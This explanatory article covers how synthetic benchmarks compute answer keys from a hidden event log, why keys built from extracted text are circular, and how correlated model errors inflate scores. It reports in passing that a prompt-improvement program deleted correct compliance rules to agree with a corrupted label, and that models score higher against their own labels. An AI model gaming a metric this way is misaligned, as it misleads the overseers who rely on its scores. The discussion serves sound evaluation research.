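# Computing benchmark answers from a hidden event log instead of from extracted text

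## The parts of a synthetic benchmark

A benchmark is a test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of questions, the correct answer to each, and a method for scoring a system's responses. Each correct answer is called a label, and the labels together form the answer key. Often, people or other AI systems produce the key by reading documents and writing down the answers.

A synthetic benchmark takes its material from an invented world. Several of those published in 2025 and 2026 start from a hidden event log. A program invents, say, a company with staff and orders, and logs everything that happens there. Fixed rules then determine the answers from that log. The tested system receives only emails, reports or chat messages based on the log, and has to work out from them what happened.

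Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defines a benchmark dataset as a curated selection of questions and answers that gives an objective measure of performance. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it equals the label. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. When a label is wrong, exact matching rejects the correct answer and gives the point to a system that repeats the labeller's mistake. Kearns lists human labelling errors among the reasons benchmark scores mislead.

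### Why real documents lack a complete record

Some questions can be answered from a document alone, such as what total an invoice shows. Questions about what happened are harder, because documents contain only what people wrote down and kept.

The emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, are the best-known corporate collection. The copy at the Library of Congress has no attachments, and some messages were removed "as part of a redaction effort due to requests from affected employees". It also contains only email, as Flynt (2026) points out in *OrgForge*, with no support tickets, incident records or financial records. Someone who searched every message and found no approval for a particular bill still couldn't tell whether Enron paid it without approval, because a manager might have approved it over the phone. In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) use the term survival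 bias for this problem, in which email threads outlast hallway conversations.

Records that software keeps automatically are better, but they still have faults. Process mining studies how organisations work by analysing event logs, which are lists of events such as the steps of a loan application. *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) sorts the faults in these logs into missing, incorrect, imprecise and irrelevant data. *Graph-based Event Log Repair* (2025) illustrates missing data with a deliberately damaged record of a loan application at a Dutch financial institution. The record is missing one event, the timestamp of another, and the activity names of two more.

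Even a perfect log of real events would not supply the correct answers for a benchmark. *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (2026) presents software that suggests where a standard improvement would fit a business process. Real logs aren't annotated with which improvement applies where, so the paper creates 17 artificial scenarios to check the suggestions against. Real event streams may also be sensitive or impossible to repeat, which is part of the reason *TRACTA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about time, uses invented events.

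### Order 17

A small example contains most of the difficulties. Ana requests order 17 on day 1. Ben approves it on day 2 and withdraws the approval on day 3. The company pays for the order on day 4. A payment violates the company's rule unless an approval by someone other than the requester is in effect when the company pays.

Real organisations have rules like this. The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules*, recommends "two sets of eyes" on grant reports to catch errors and to limit how much of the process one person controls.

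To compute the label, a program reads the events in order and tracks the requester r and the set S of people whose approvals are currently in effect.

| Day | Event | Requester r | Standing approvals S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana requests order 17 | Ana | nobody |
| 2 | Ben approves | Ana | Ben |
| 3 | Ben withdraws the approval | Ana | nobody |
| 4 | The company pays | Ana | nobody |

At the time of payment, the program removes r from S and labels the payment a "violation" exactly when nobody remains (S ∖ {r} = ∅). Nobody remains here, so the label is "violation".

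The program has to determine which approvals stood on day 4, because an approval somewhere in the history is not enough. If the same four events had happened in a different order, with the company paying before Ben withdrew, S would have contained Ben and the label would have been "no violation". If Ana had approved her own order after Ben's withdrawal, S would have contained Ana, the program would have removed her, and the label would still have been "violation".

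### From the log to the score

The four events make up the hidden event log, L. Papers also call it a latent log, and many use "ground truth" for the log, the labels or both. The label rule, f, is the program that takes L and returns the label. For order 17, f(L) = "violation".

Rendering turns L into the text T that the tested system reads. For order 17, T might be three emails and a payment notice among a few hundred messages about other things. In the email on day 3, Ben could ask to have his name taken off 17 until the supplier calls back, without using the word "withdraw".

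The system then has to recover the events from the text, which is extraction, and the events that it recovers form the extracted log, X. From X it reasons to an answer, and a scorer compares the answer with the label. The whole chain is

L → T → X → answer → score

with a second, shorter route from L through f to the label, which meets the first only at the scorer. With exact matching, the score is 1 if the answer equals f(L) and 0 otherwise.

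| Part | For order 17 | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden event log L | Four dated events | The benchmark's authors and their programs |
| Label f(L) | "Violation" | The scorer |
| Text T | Three emails and a payment notice | The tested system |
| Extracted log X | Whatever events the system recovers | The tested system, and researchers if it writes X out |
| Answer | "Violation" or "no violation" | The tested system and the scorer |

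Suppose the system classifies Ben's day-3 email as small talk. Its X then holds a request, an approval and a payment. Correct reasoning over those three events gives "no violation", which scores 0. Another system might extract all four events but fail to apply the rule that a withdrawal cancels an approval. It would also answer "no violation" and score 0.

*Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) describes a full-scale benchmark with these parts, about people's daily lives instead of purchase orders. The hidden log covers 30 days of an invented person's meals, sleep, work, exercise and social life. A program derives five partial and often biased sources from it: a profile, a planner, a daily self-report, a log of payments and work hours, and a fitness device's log. Templates turn each source into prose. In some tests, the language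 model GPT-5.4 extracts the answer that each source supports, and a separate program decides between these answers. In others, a language model reads the prose and answers directly, so there is no separate X to inspect.

In one worked case, the question is what share of an accountant's meals were home-cooked, and the possible answers are under 40%, 40 to 69%, and 70% or more. The hidden log contains 92 meals, 52 of them home-cooked. That is 56.5%, so the correct label is the middle option. But the accountant's self-reports add up to 67 home-cooked meals out of 93, or 72%. On 6 January, for example, the log has one home-cooked meal out of three, while the self-report has three out of three. The planner and the payment log also suggest 70% or more, and the device log contains nothing about food. Reading the text directly, GPT-5.4 chose the middle option and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the top one.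 Only the log is enough to determine the correct answer, and a human labeller with the same five documents could reasonably have agreed with Gemini.

The separation works only if the log stays hidden. In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar and colleagues simulate office projects lasting several months. They generate staff lists, task plans and daily work diaries, but give the tested systems only the emails. A system that could read the diaries would skip most of the work the benchmark is meant to measure.

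### Text first or facts first

A benchmark author can either collect or generate text and then extract the answers from it, or decide on the facts first and then write the text from them.

Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, argues that generating text first and then extracting answers from it has damaged the benchmarks of AI memory. The example is LoCoMo, whose makers generated long conversations and then extracted questions and answers from them. Spencer cites an audit by Penfield Labs that found score-corrupting errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 answers, or 6.4%. This is only one audit of one benchmark, and other answer keys may have fewer errors; Spencer also cites an average error rate of 3.3% across a range of machine-learning test sets. But errors of this size matter when systems have similar scores, as in Spencer's own short-history comparison, where three of the memory systems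 scored 91.0%, 93.2% and 94.2%.

In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) fills a database with every person, relationship and fact, and then generates leases and other business documents from it. The rent, for example, can be looked up in the database instead of extracted from a lease.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, start from the document in some cases and from the data in others, within a single benchmark of 370 business documents. For most real documents, they run several extraction systems from different model families, and a value becomes a candidate label when all the systems agree on it. They handle disagreements by tightening an ambiguous question or having a reviewer check the page. They rejected the simpler option of trusting one extractor because the answer key would repeat that extractor's mistakes, a circularity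 that a hidden log avoids. For very long lists, with thousands of similar rows that people misread, they work "data first and document second". They decide what the records contain, and then code lays them out as a PDF that imitates a real filing.

The real documents have layouts, scanning noise and variety that no generator would produce, while the synthetic lists have exact values at any length. The synthetic lists also introduce a new kind of fault, because the program that writes the document can write the facts incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues checked the finished PDFs by running extraction systems over them, and the disagreements exposed bugs in the layout code. Setting the facts first moves the risk of error from reading the document to writing it. I would still rather have the risk there, since the author controls the writing and can compare the result with the log.

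Facts-first construction does not guarantee a computed key, either. *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* provides an artificial log of 200 process runs for each of its 17 scenarios, but its labels were derived by hand. *WinSyn* generates its reference answers from small, relevant pieces of the simulated project to reduce mistakes. A computed key also requires writing f as a program and running it on L.

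### Determinism and seeds

A label rule should be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and it should depend only on the log. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) describes its label functions as pure functions of the log in this sense, with no model or intermediate state. Given the four events of order 17, f returns "violation" every time, on any computer.

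Generators draw the log's names, dates and events at random, since a company in which every order followed the same course would make a poor test. The numbers behind these draws only look random. A program computes them all from one starting number, the seed, so the same seed always produces the same world.

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) generates a whole fictional company from a seed and four settings (industry, size, business model and the software it uses). An automatic test regenerates the collection of companies and questions from the seeds and checks that every file matches the stored one byte for byte. Each part of the generator uses its own stream of random numbers, so a change to the chat messages, for example, does not alter the support tickets.

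A new seed produces a new world with the same kinds of question. Yang and colleagues cross 480 invented people with 18 question templates and 4 seeds, which gives 34,560 labelled questions. Roig regenerates documents from new seeds so that a system cannot do well by memorising the old ones.

The text is often less repeatable than the log. Yang and colleagues use templates that always produce the same prose from the same source. Spencer has a language model write the chats and emails. The companies that serve such models offered no way to fix a seed, so rerunning the generator gives the same facts in different words.

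A deterministic label can still be wrong. Suppose a programmer codes the rule for order 17 as "no violation if anyone other than the requester has approved". The program finds Ben's approval on day 2, ignores day 3, and returns "no violation" every time. Or suppose the log stores only dates, and Ben withdraws his approval on the same day that the company pays. The label then depends on which event the program reads first. Fixing the reading order makes the label repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

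Gruenbaum and colleagues search their keys for defects of this kind. If a question asks for the three customers with the most support tickets, and third and fourth place are tied, two answers are equally correct but the key holds only one. A bug in the generator can also produce rows that break the database's own design, so that a question no longer means what its author intended. One early question linked recorded calls to customer contacts through an internal identifier. Its answer was correct for the stored data, but the call system that the agents had to use did not show that identifier, so no agent could have made the link.

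## Why an answer key computed from extracted events is circular

A label rule will run on any log in the right format. The label functions in *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* accept a suitable log from any tool. Someone with documents but no record of what happened could run an extractor over the text, apply the rule f to the extracted log X, and use f(X) as the answer key. The rule would be exact and would produce the same labels every time, but the key would depend on one program's reading of the text, and the benchmark exists partly to test whether systems read that text correctly.

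In the order 17 example, if the benchmark author's own extractor mistakes Ben's day-3 email for small talk, the withdrawal is missing from X and f(X) = "no violation". The label is wrong even though the rule works correctly on the three remaining events.

Two systems now take the test. One uses the author's extractor, and the other understands Ben's email.

| Tested system | Events it recovers | Answer | Score against f(L) | Score against f(X) |
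|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the author's extractor | Request, approval, payment | "No violation" | 0 | 1 |
| Understands the email | All four | "Violation" | 1 | 0 |

The same problem arises with any rule and any email. Let X be the log the author extracted, X′ the log the tested system extracts, and f the rule that computes an answer from a log. A system that reasons correctly answers f(X′), and it earns a point whenever f(X′) = f(X). If it uses the author's extractor, and the extractor gives the same output each time, then X′ = X and the system scores 100% on any set of documents, because the score only compares the extractor's output with itself. This would be true even if the extractor returned an empty log for every document.

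Some extraction errors don't change the answer key. If the extractor had dated Ana's request a day early, the label for order 17 would have been the same. The damage to the key depends on how often f(X) differs from f(L), and researchers can measure this directly only if they have L.

### How far the score can be off

For yes/no questions, three numbers determine the size of the effect. Let a be the share of questions on which the key is wrong, b the share on which the tested system is wrong, and c the share on which both are wrong. At least one of them is wrong on a + b − c of the questions, so both are right on 1 − a − b + c. They also agree when both are wrong, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. Adding those c questions gives

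agreement = 1 − a − b + 2c

The system's true accuracy is 1 − b, so the score exceeds it by 2c − a. The score is too high if the system repeats more than half of the key's errors and too low if it repeats fewer than half. Since c lies between 0 and a, the score is never off by more than a.

In the table, the key is wrong on 10% of questions (a = 0.10). "Independent" means that the system is equally likely to err whether the key is right or wrong, so c = ab.

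| Tested system | b | c | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the key's extractor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 90% |
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 0.10 | 0.01 | 82% | 90% |
| More accurate, independent errors | 0.05 | 0.005 | 86% | 95% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 90% | 100% |

The system in the third row makes half as many mistakes as the one that shares the extractor, yet scores 14 points lower. Even a perfect system scores 10 points lower. A system with b = 0.10 benefits even if it shares only some of the key's errors. It ties with the 95%-accurate system if it repeats 30% of them, and with the perfect system if it repeats half.

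Independent errors do less harm. They lower the scores and bring them closer together, so that true accuracies of 90% and 95% might become 82% and 86%, but the better system still scores higher on average as long as the key is right more than half the time. Errors in real keys don't always follow this pattern, even when the key and the systems share no extractor. According to Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs*, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third lowest on GSM8K before a revision that dealt with 88 flawed questions, and second highest afterwards. Some of the 88 had ambiguous wording or grading faults instead of wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) reports a similar case in image recognition, where a slightly larger share of originally mislabelled pictures puts a smaller network ahead of a larger one on the corrected labels.

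A low overall error rate can also hide where the errors are concentrated. If 1,000 orders include 100 true violations and the extractor misses the withdrawal in 30 of those, the key is still right on 97% of the orders. But the scorer counts 30 false alarms against a system that finds all 100 violations, and gives full marks to a system that misses the same 30 as the key. Those 30 all involve the indirectly worded emails that make the benchmark worth running.

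Medical researchers have the same problem when they assess a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the older test detects only half of the real cases. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test appears to detect 80% of cases, which is correct. If their results among sick patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%, although its accuracy has not changed. Switching to a different metric does not solve the problem. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that with imperfect reference labels, a classifier no better than chance can get a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that is generally considered robust.

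If the errors are independent, the key's known error rate can be used to correct the score afterwards. Solving the formula for b gives b = (1 − a − agreement) / (1 − 2a), and a score of 82% correctly returns 0.10. But the 100% score from the shared extractor gives −0.125, which is not a possible error rate. Lam and Stork, in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assume independence for their main result and give only upper and lower bounds on the true error rate when that assumption fails. In the simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly once the errors of the test and the reference depended on each other.

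### Models that share only some errors

Few authors would knowingly test an extractor against its own output. More often, the answer key comes from one language model and the tested system uses another, or a later version of the same one. In those cases, c lies between the two extremes.

Even a single model does not repeat itself perfectly. If it answers "violation" on 90% of runs and "no violation" on the rest, two separate runs agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, prove that a model's own labels still favour it on average. Suppose that T models answer a question, and that model i gives answer y with probability pᵢ(y). Average the models' expected agreement with their own labels, and subtract their average agreement with labels from a model picked at random from the group. The difference is

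(1 / 2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer with the same probabilities. The proof doesn't use the correct answer, so models gain from writing their own key whether or not their answers are right.

Yuan and colleagues also measured the gain with seven language models. They kept the human-written questions and replaced the human labels with each model's own. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models. This ratio was 0.092 higher with the model's own labels in mathematics and 0.055 higher in language understanding. In separate tests, the advantages of choosing the questions and of wording them were much smaller. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding.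 In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) let models both write and grade tests of machine translation, and each model ranked itself first.

Using a different model to extract the key reduces the overlap in errors, but by less than it would if the models erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random picking among the three wrong options would give 33%. (With more than two options, the 2c in the formula becomes c(1 + g), where g is this rate of agreement.) Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their architectures and providers differed.

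Kim and colleagues then used individual models' answers as keys for scoring the other models. Each key overrated models less accurate than the one that produced it, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models. The formula accounts for part of this pattern. A system can't share more errors with the key than it makes, so if its error rate is less than half of the key's, it repeats fewer than half of the key's errors and scores too low.

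Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report the newest figures in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had models judge which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were 91 to 93% accurate on one set of 400 pairs. These models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If the key and the system have the same error rate a, and their errors have correlation ρ, then c = a² + ρa(1 − a). The next table applies this formula to a key and a system that are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions.

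| Source of the correlation | ρ | c | Score at 90% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.010 | 82.0% |
| One frontier model, one smaller open-weight model | 0.07 | 0.016 | 83.3% |
| Ten judges built from five open-weight models | 0.21 | 0.029 | 85.8% |
| Three frontier models from different companies | 0.56 | 0.060 | 92.1% |
| Same extractor, same output | 1 | 0.100 | 100% |

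These correlations come from judging responses, and extraction may produce different ones, so the scores only illustrate how large the effect could be. Still, changing suppliers is not enough to make errors independent. At a correlation of about 0.44, the score is right only by accident, because the points gained from shared errors cancel the points lost to the key's other errors.

Questions that are hard for every model could produce a correlation between models, so Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the open-weight models' results to measure it. The average correlation between frontier models on that dataset stayed at 0.47. They did not identify the cause.

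### Keys made by extraction in practice

MedCalc-Bench, a public benchmark of medical score calculations, has almost exactly the structure f(X). Each of its roughly 11,000 questions pairs a patient's note with one of 55 scores that doctors compute from symptoms, laboratory values and similar facts. For the answer key, GPT-4 extracted those facts from the note, and Python scripts then applied each score's formula.

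Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the key. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each of the 1,047 test labels five times, along with the facts GPT-4 had extracted. For 279 labels (26.6%), at least four of the five runs reported an error. A separate Gemini set-up, given the note and the question but not the old label, then recomputed every answer five times. The runs agreed well enough to give a new label for 887 questions. Of these new labels, 220 differed from the old one by more than 5%, and another 66 were "not available" because the note didn't support the calculation. At least 27% of the test labels were therefore probably wrong or impossible to compute.

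In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and the formula used the value even though it was physiologically impossible. Other errors were in the scripts, one of which counted part of a coma score twice. A hidden log would have prevented the haemoglobin error but not the double counting, which is a fault in the calculation f.

In the last stage, three physicians answered 50 questions without seeing either set of labels. The recomputed labels matched their answers on 37 questions, and the original labels matched on 10. The 50 questions came from the cases where the two sets differed most, so the original key as a whole is much better than 10 in 50 suggests. Only one physician handled each case, and physicians make mistakes, but the gap is too large for these limitations to explain.

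The faulty key understated the accuracy of current models. Four frontier models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the revised ones. Correcting the key should raise scores when newer systems avoid many of the mistakes that an older extractor introduced into it.

Developers also use benchmark labels as training rewards, and a wrong key then changes the system itself. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on the original labels and one on the recomputed labels. Both began at 28% on the physicians' 50 questions. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recomputed labels averaged 51.9%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt-improvement program that deleted correct compliance rules to agree with one corrupted label.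 Training on f(X) and then testing on f(X) can thus raise c even for a system whose errors were independent at first.

Circularity can have little effect on scores when the labels are good. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the training and test labels of a model called Laya came from the same generator. An independent labeller disagreed with about 3.5% of the test labels. On one set of 224 questions, Laya scored 90.2% against the original labels and 89.6% against the independent ones.

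LoCoMo's key also came from finished text. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), the source of the 6.4% error rate, describes some of the 99 errors. One answer in the key is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation contains only "this beauty" and a picture captioned "a red sports car". The car's name came from an internal field of stock-photo search terms that no tested system receives. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday" in a conversation that took place on a Thursday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker, so a system that correctly tracks who said what is marked wrong.

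Correct answers alone can therefore earn at most about 93.6% on LoCoMo. A higher score means that the system has repeated some of the key's errors or that the scorer has accepted wrong answers. In the same audit, LoCoMo's language-model judge accepted 63% of the deliberately wrong answers. Penfield has an interest in the result because it works on its own memory project, but the full list of errors and the scripts are public, and Spencer points to an open issue on the benchmark's repository that supports the findings. The audit establishes how often the key is wrong but not how many of those errors the tested systems share, so it can't show which systems the key favours.

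One of the test suites in Wahi has a key of this kind. It compares a language model's ratings of code quality with reference scores for 54 directories of code. Senior engineers scored 15 of them, and a model scored the other 39 after being tuned until its scores came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. For 72% of the suite, the result therefore measures agreement with a calibrated model. Wahi is unusually frank about this and does not call the labels expert judgements.

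Process mining has a version of this problem even without language models. A discovery algorithm infers a process model from an event log, and two algorithms given the same log often produce different models. *String Diagrams for Process Mining* (Lee, Tiňo and Styles, 2026) reduces each model to a signature, a list of its activities and the types of object that go into and come out of each. Comparing two signatures shows whether the models have the same structure, but checking whether either model is correct required a known true signature. One discovered model matched it exactly, and the other contained it plus extra behaviour. If both algorithms had added the same extra behaviour, their models would have matched each other perfectly.

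### When there is no hidden log

Real documents have no hidden log, so the answer key has to come from human readers or extraction, or there is no benchmark. Wahi had a model assign most of the code-quality labels because the alternative was no benchmark. Ye and colleagues expect model-assisted keys to become more common because physicians have little time to label thousands of notes.

An extracted key with few errors is good enough for coarse comparisons. Shared errors can change the gap between two systems' scores by at most twice the key's error rate. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, any two systems more than 6 points apart are ranked correctly on that test, whatever errors they share with the extractor. At LoCoMo's error rate, the margin would be almost 13 points even with a flawless scorer, and many published comparisons have smaller gaps.

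Human labelling removes the extractor. For *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) built 470 questions on venture-financing documents, and a human read each document and recorded the answer with a supporting quotation. Alam kept models out of this step because a model-written key could contain the same errors as the tested model's answers, and those errors would then be scored as correct. Alam used models only to flag suspicious labels. They flagged seven questions, which Alam dropped because all seven allowed two readings.

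If people can't label everything, a second extractor from another model family will catch some of the first one's mistakes. ExtractBench accepts a candidate label only when several families agree. But correlated votes hold less independent information than the number of judges suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges amount to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ measures how correlated the judges are. Their ten open-weight judges amount to about 3.5, and their three frontier models to 1.4. The formula doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which was 93% for the three frontier models. But because the votes are correlated, even a unanimous vote can carry a shared mistake into the key.

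Switching from language models to another type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a decision model as a judge, and language models also made nearly all of its confident errors. Possible causes include shared training and overly literal reading. Some of the overlap may also come from the text itself, since an email as indirect as Ben's could mislead any reader.

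*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines 366 diary-style entries that a language model wrote about Renze's life. A check using another model found that records supported the central scene in only 12 of them. Renze acknowledged that judging one model's inventions with another's labels is circular, and had two raters from a different model family repeat the check on samples of 60 entries. They confirmed that almost none of the scenes held up, but the finer classification depended on the rater, with the share of entries judged to put an invented scene in a real setting ranging from 43% to 82%.

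When people check only part of an answer key, the choice of questions affects which errors they find. Ye and colleagues sent their physicians the cases where GPT-4's labels and Gemini's differed most. This is an efficient way to find errors, but a question on which both models made the same mistake would never have reached a physician. Voting across five Gemini runs doesn't solve this, because the runs share a model and a prompt. Ye and colleagues note that a consistent misreading of a scoring rule would survive the vote.

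A random sample avoids that gap. With trusted labels for the sample, researchers can count a, b and c directly for each tested system. Kim and colleagues recommend a separate calibration for every pair of judge and tested model. But the sample has to be large. If the key and a system share errors on 3% of questions, a sample of 100 will contain about three such questions on average, but could easily contain one or six by chance. Since c counts twice in the formula, the difference between one and six changes the estimated score by 10 points.

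## Generating the hidden event log

A program that writes a hidden event log has to simulate the world in which the events happen. It needs a state (everything currently true in that world) and a list of the kinds of event that can change the state. Each kind of event has preconditions that must be true before it can happen. A clock gives every event a time, and a seed fixes the random choices.

For purchase orders like order 17, the state could consist of the requester r, the set S of people whose approvals are in effect, and whether the company has paid.

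| Event | Precondition | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Someone requests the order | The order doesn't exist yet | That person becomes r |
| Someone approves it | The order exists and is unpaid | That person joins S |
| Someone withdraws an approval | That person is in S and the order is unpaid | That person leaves S |
| The company pays | The order exists and is unpaid | The order becomes paid |

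The program starts from an initial state s₀ and repeatedly draws a possible event e. It checks the event's precondition against the current state s and discards the event if the check fails. Otherwise it computes the new state, s′ = step(s, e), moves the clock forward and adds e to the log with its time. Anyone who has s₀ and the complete log can replay the events to find out what was true at any moment.

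The preconditions allow some actions that the company's rule forbids. For example, Ana can approve her own order, and the company can pay for an order that nobody has approved. If payment required a valid approval, every label would be "no violation" and the questions would test nothing. Preconditions should exclude only what makes no sense, such as Ben withdrawing an approval he never gave.

### Earlier simulated worlds

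Researchers generated questions from simulated worlds long before language models could write convincing emails. bAbI, which Weston and colleagues at Facebook published in 2015, simulates characters who walk between rooms and pick things up. It describes their actions in simple sentences and generates questions such as "Where is the milk?" CLEVR, published by Johnson and colleagues in 2017, does the same with pictures. A program places coloured shapes in a scene, draws the image, and computes each answer from its list of the shapes. Within a few years, neural networks could answer nearly all the questions in both.

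TextWorld (2018) generates text-adventure games, in which a player types commands and the program updates the world. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can simulate environments, still takes some of its material from TextWorld.

A language model that runs the whole world is more flexible than hand-written code, but it can lose track of the state. *GlobeBench* describes an earlier benchmark, EnvSimBench, which analyzes cases where the model wrongly detects a rule violation and blocks an action that the real environment would have accepted. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models updated a world's state as a story unfolded. Scores fell as the researchers removed pre-built structure from the world, and every model did worst at checking causal relations. In a benchmark generator, mistakes like these would cause errors in the answer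 key.

A compromise is to have a model write the simulator's code and then test the code. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) takes this approach and tests each simulator by applying fixed rules to the list of events it produces. The rules catch faults such as an effect that comes before its cause. The same kind of check can catch faults in hand-written generators, for instance by searching a finished log for withdrawals with no earlier approval.

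### RIKER: a database before any document

RIKER, Roig's benchmark of generated business documents, uses a relational database as its hidden record and has no simulated days. Templates filled from the database produce leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. For each lease, the database lists the parties, dates and amounts, and whether each optional clause is present or absent.

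The difficult part is making the documents agree with one another. If a program picked the manager's name for each staff evaluation at random from a list of 50, two evaluations from the same department would name the same manager only 2% of the time. RIKER avoids this by first filling shared lists of names, which Roig calls global entity pools, and storing the relationships between their members. The same agent's name then appears on a lease, on the report that agent filed about it, and on the agent's evaluation. This allows questions that cover several documents, such as which manager gave the most evaluations in a quarter. Roig's main collections range from 110 to 637 documents.

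Generating the event log doesn't involve a language model, so model errors can't reach the database. Changing the seed also makes it easy to check how much a score depends on one invented world. Roig generated four collections of about 400 documents each, with the same settings but different seeds, and tested four models on all of them.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
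| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82.9% | 84.4% | 1.5 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 83.0% | 84.4% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 78.9% | 81.4% | 2.5 points |
| Granite-4-Small | 33.8% | 39.9% | 6.1 points |

Only the large differences between models persist when the seed changes. GLM-4.5 was ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 on two of the collections and behind on the other two, so an author who published only one collection could have reported either order.

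A database of facts can lose the history that some questions need. If the row for order 17 had a single field for the current approver, the program would write "Ben" on day 2 and erase it on day 3. The row would be correct on day 4, but it wouldn't show whether the company had a valid approval on day 2. RIKER's leases have start and end dates, so its questions can include how many leases were active in a given quarter, and approvals would need start and end dates too.

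### The life-script sampler: facts with dates

In Spencer's *Ground Truth First*, a seeded program called the life-script sampler generates a timeline of facts about a fictional person before any text exists. Each fact has a validity interval, which is the period during which it is true. It also has a volatility class, which describes how long that sort of fact tends to last (permanent, durable, slow-changing, transient or ephemeral). Its source channel specifies whether the person mentions it in a chat, sends it in an email or receives it in one.

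In this format, Ben's approval of order 17 is a fact valid from day 2 to day 3, so the order has a valid approval as of day 2 but not as of day 4. Spencer uses intervals this way for six people with nine-week histories, asking 108 questions as of weeks three, six and nine.

The volatility class helps with another kind of mistake, confusing permanent facts with temporary ones. In Spencer's tests, a memory system stored an allergy as the person's current state of health and later replaced it with a passing cold. The script contains the intended class of each fact, so Spencer could count how often facts ended up in the right one, which was 120 times out of 161.

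The channel separates what the person said from what others claimed. If a supplier emails Ana that Ben has approved order 17, the email shows only that the supplier claimed this, and Ben may not have approved the order. Spencer plants such false claims in received mail to test whether a memory system repeats them as facts.

The sampler runs before any model generates text, so its facts are as safe from model errors as RIKER's. But they are less varied than you might expect from the number of people. Three of the 14 people with short histories were built by hand. The six with long histories come from only two of the sampler's three character types, with four from the same type, and people of the same type share an outline of facts about their work. Outsiders also couldn't rerun the seeds when the preprint appeared. The abstract describes the generator as released, but according to the reproducibility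 statement, the package was still in preparation.

### OrgForge: models propose and code decides

A company is harder to script than one person's life because people's actions affect their colleagues. Flynt's OrgForge simulates a software company day by day and uses language models to suggest what its staff might do. Flynt defines the simulation as M = (S, P, V, E), where S is now the state of the whole company.

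| Part | Role in the simulation |
|---|---|
| S, state | System health, team morale, open incidents and tickets, and each engineer's stress |
| P, planners | Language models that propose each department's activities for the day |
| V, validator | Code that accepts or rejects each proposal |
| E, events | The hidden event log, to which the engine can add but from which it never deletes |

The engineering department plans first and the others respond to its plans. Each planner receives its department's events from the past seven days, a list of staff with their stress levels, and the open tickets. It returns proposals in a structured format. The validator compares each proposal with the state and the log, and returns 1 to accept it or 0 to reject it.

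The validator makes five checks. Everyone named in the proposal must be an existing employee. The event must be of a known type. Celebrations, hackathons and quiet "deep work" aren't allowed while system health is below 40 out of 100. Some events need a gap between them, such as nine days between retrospectives. An intervention to raise morale is allowed only when morale is at or below 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

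These checks exclude nonexistent people and implausible days, but they are looser than the preconditions for order 17. An unfamiliar event type still passes if the planner names a familiar document type for it, such as a ticket or an email. For an early 22-day run, Flynt restricted the validator to a fixed list of event types.

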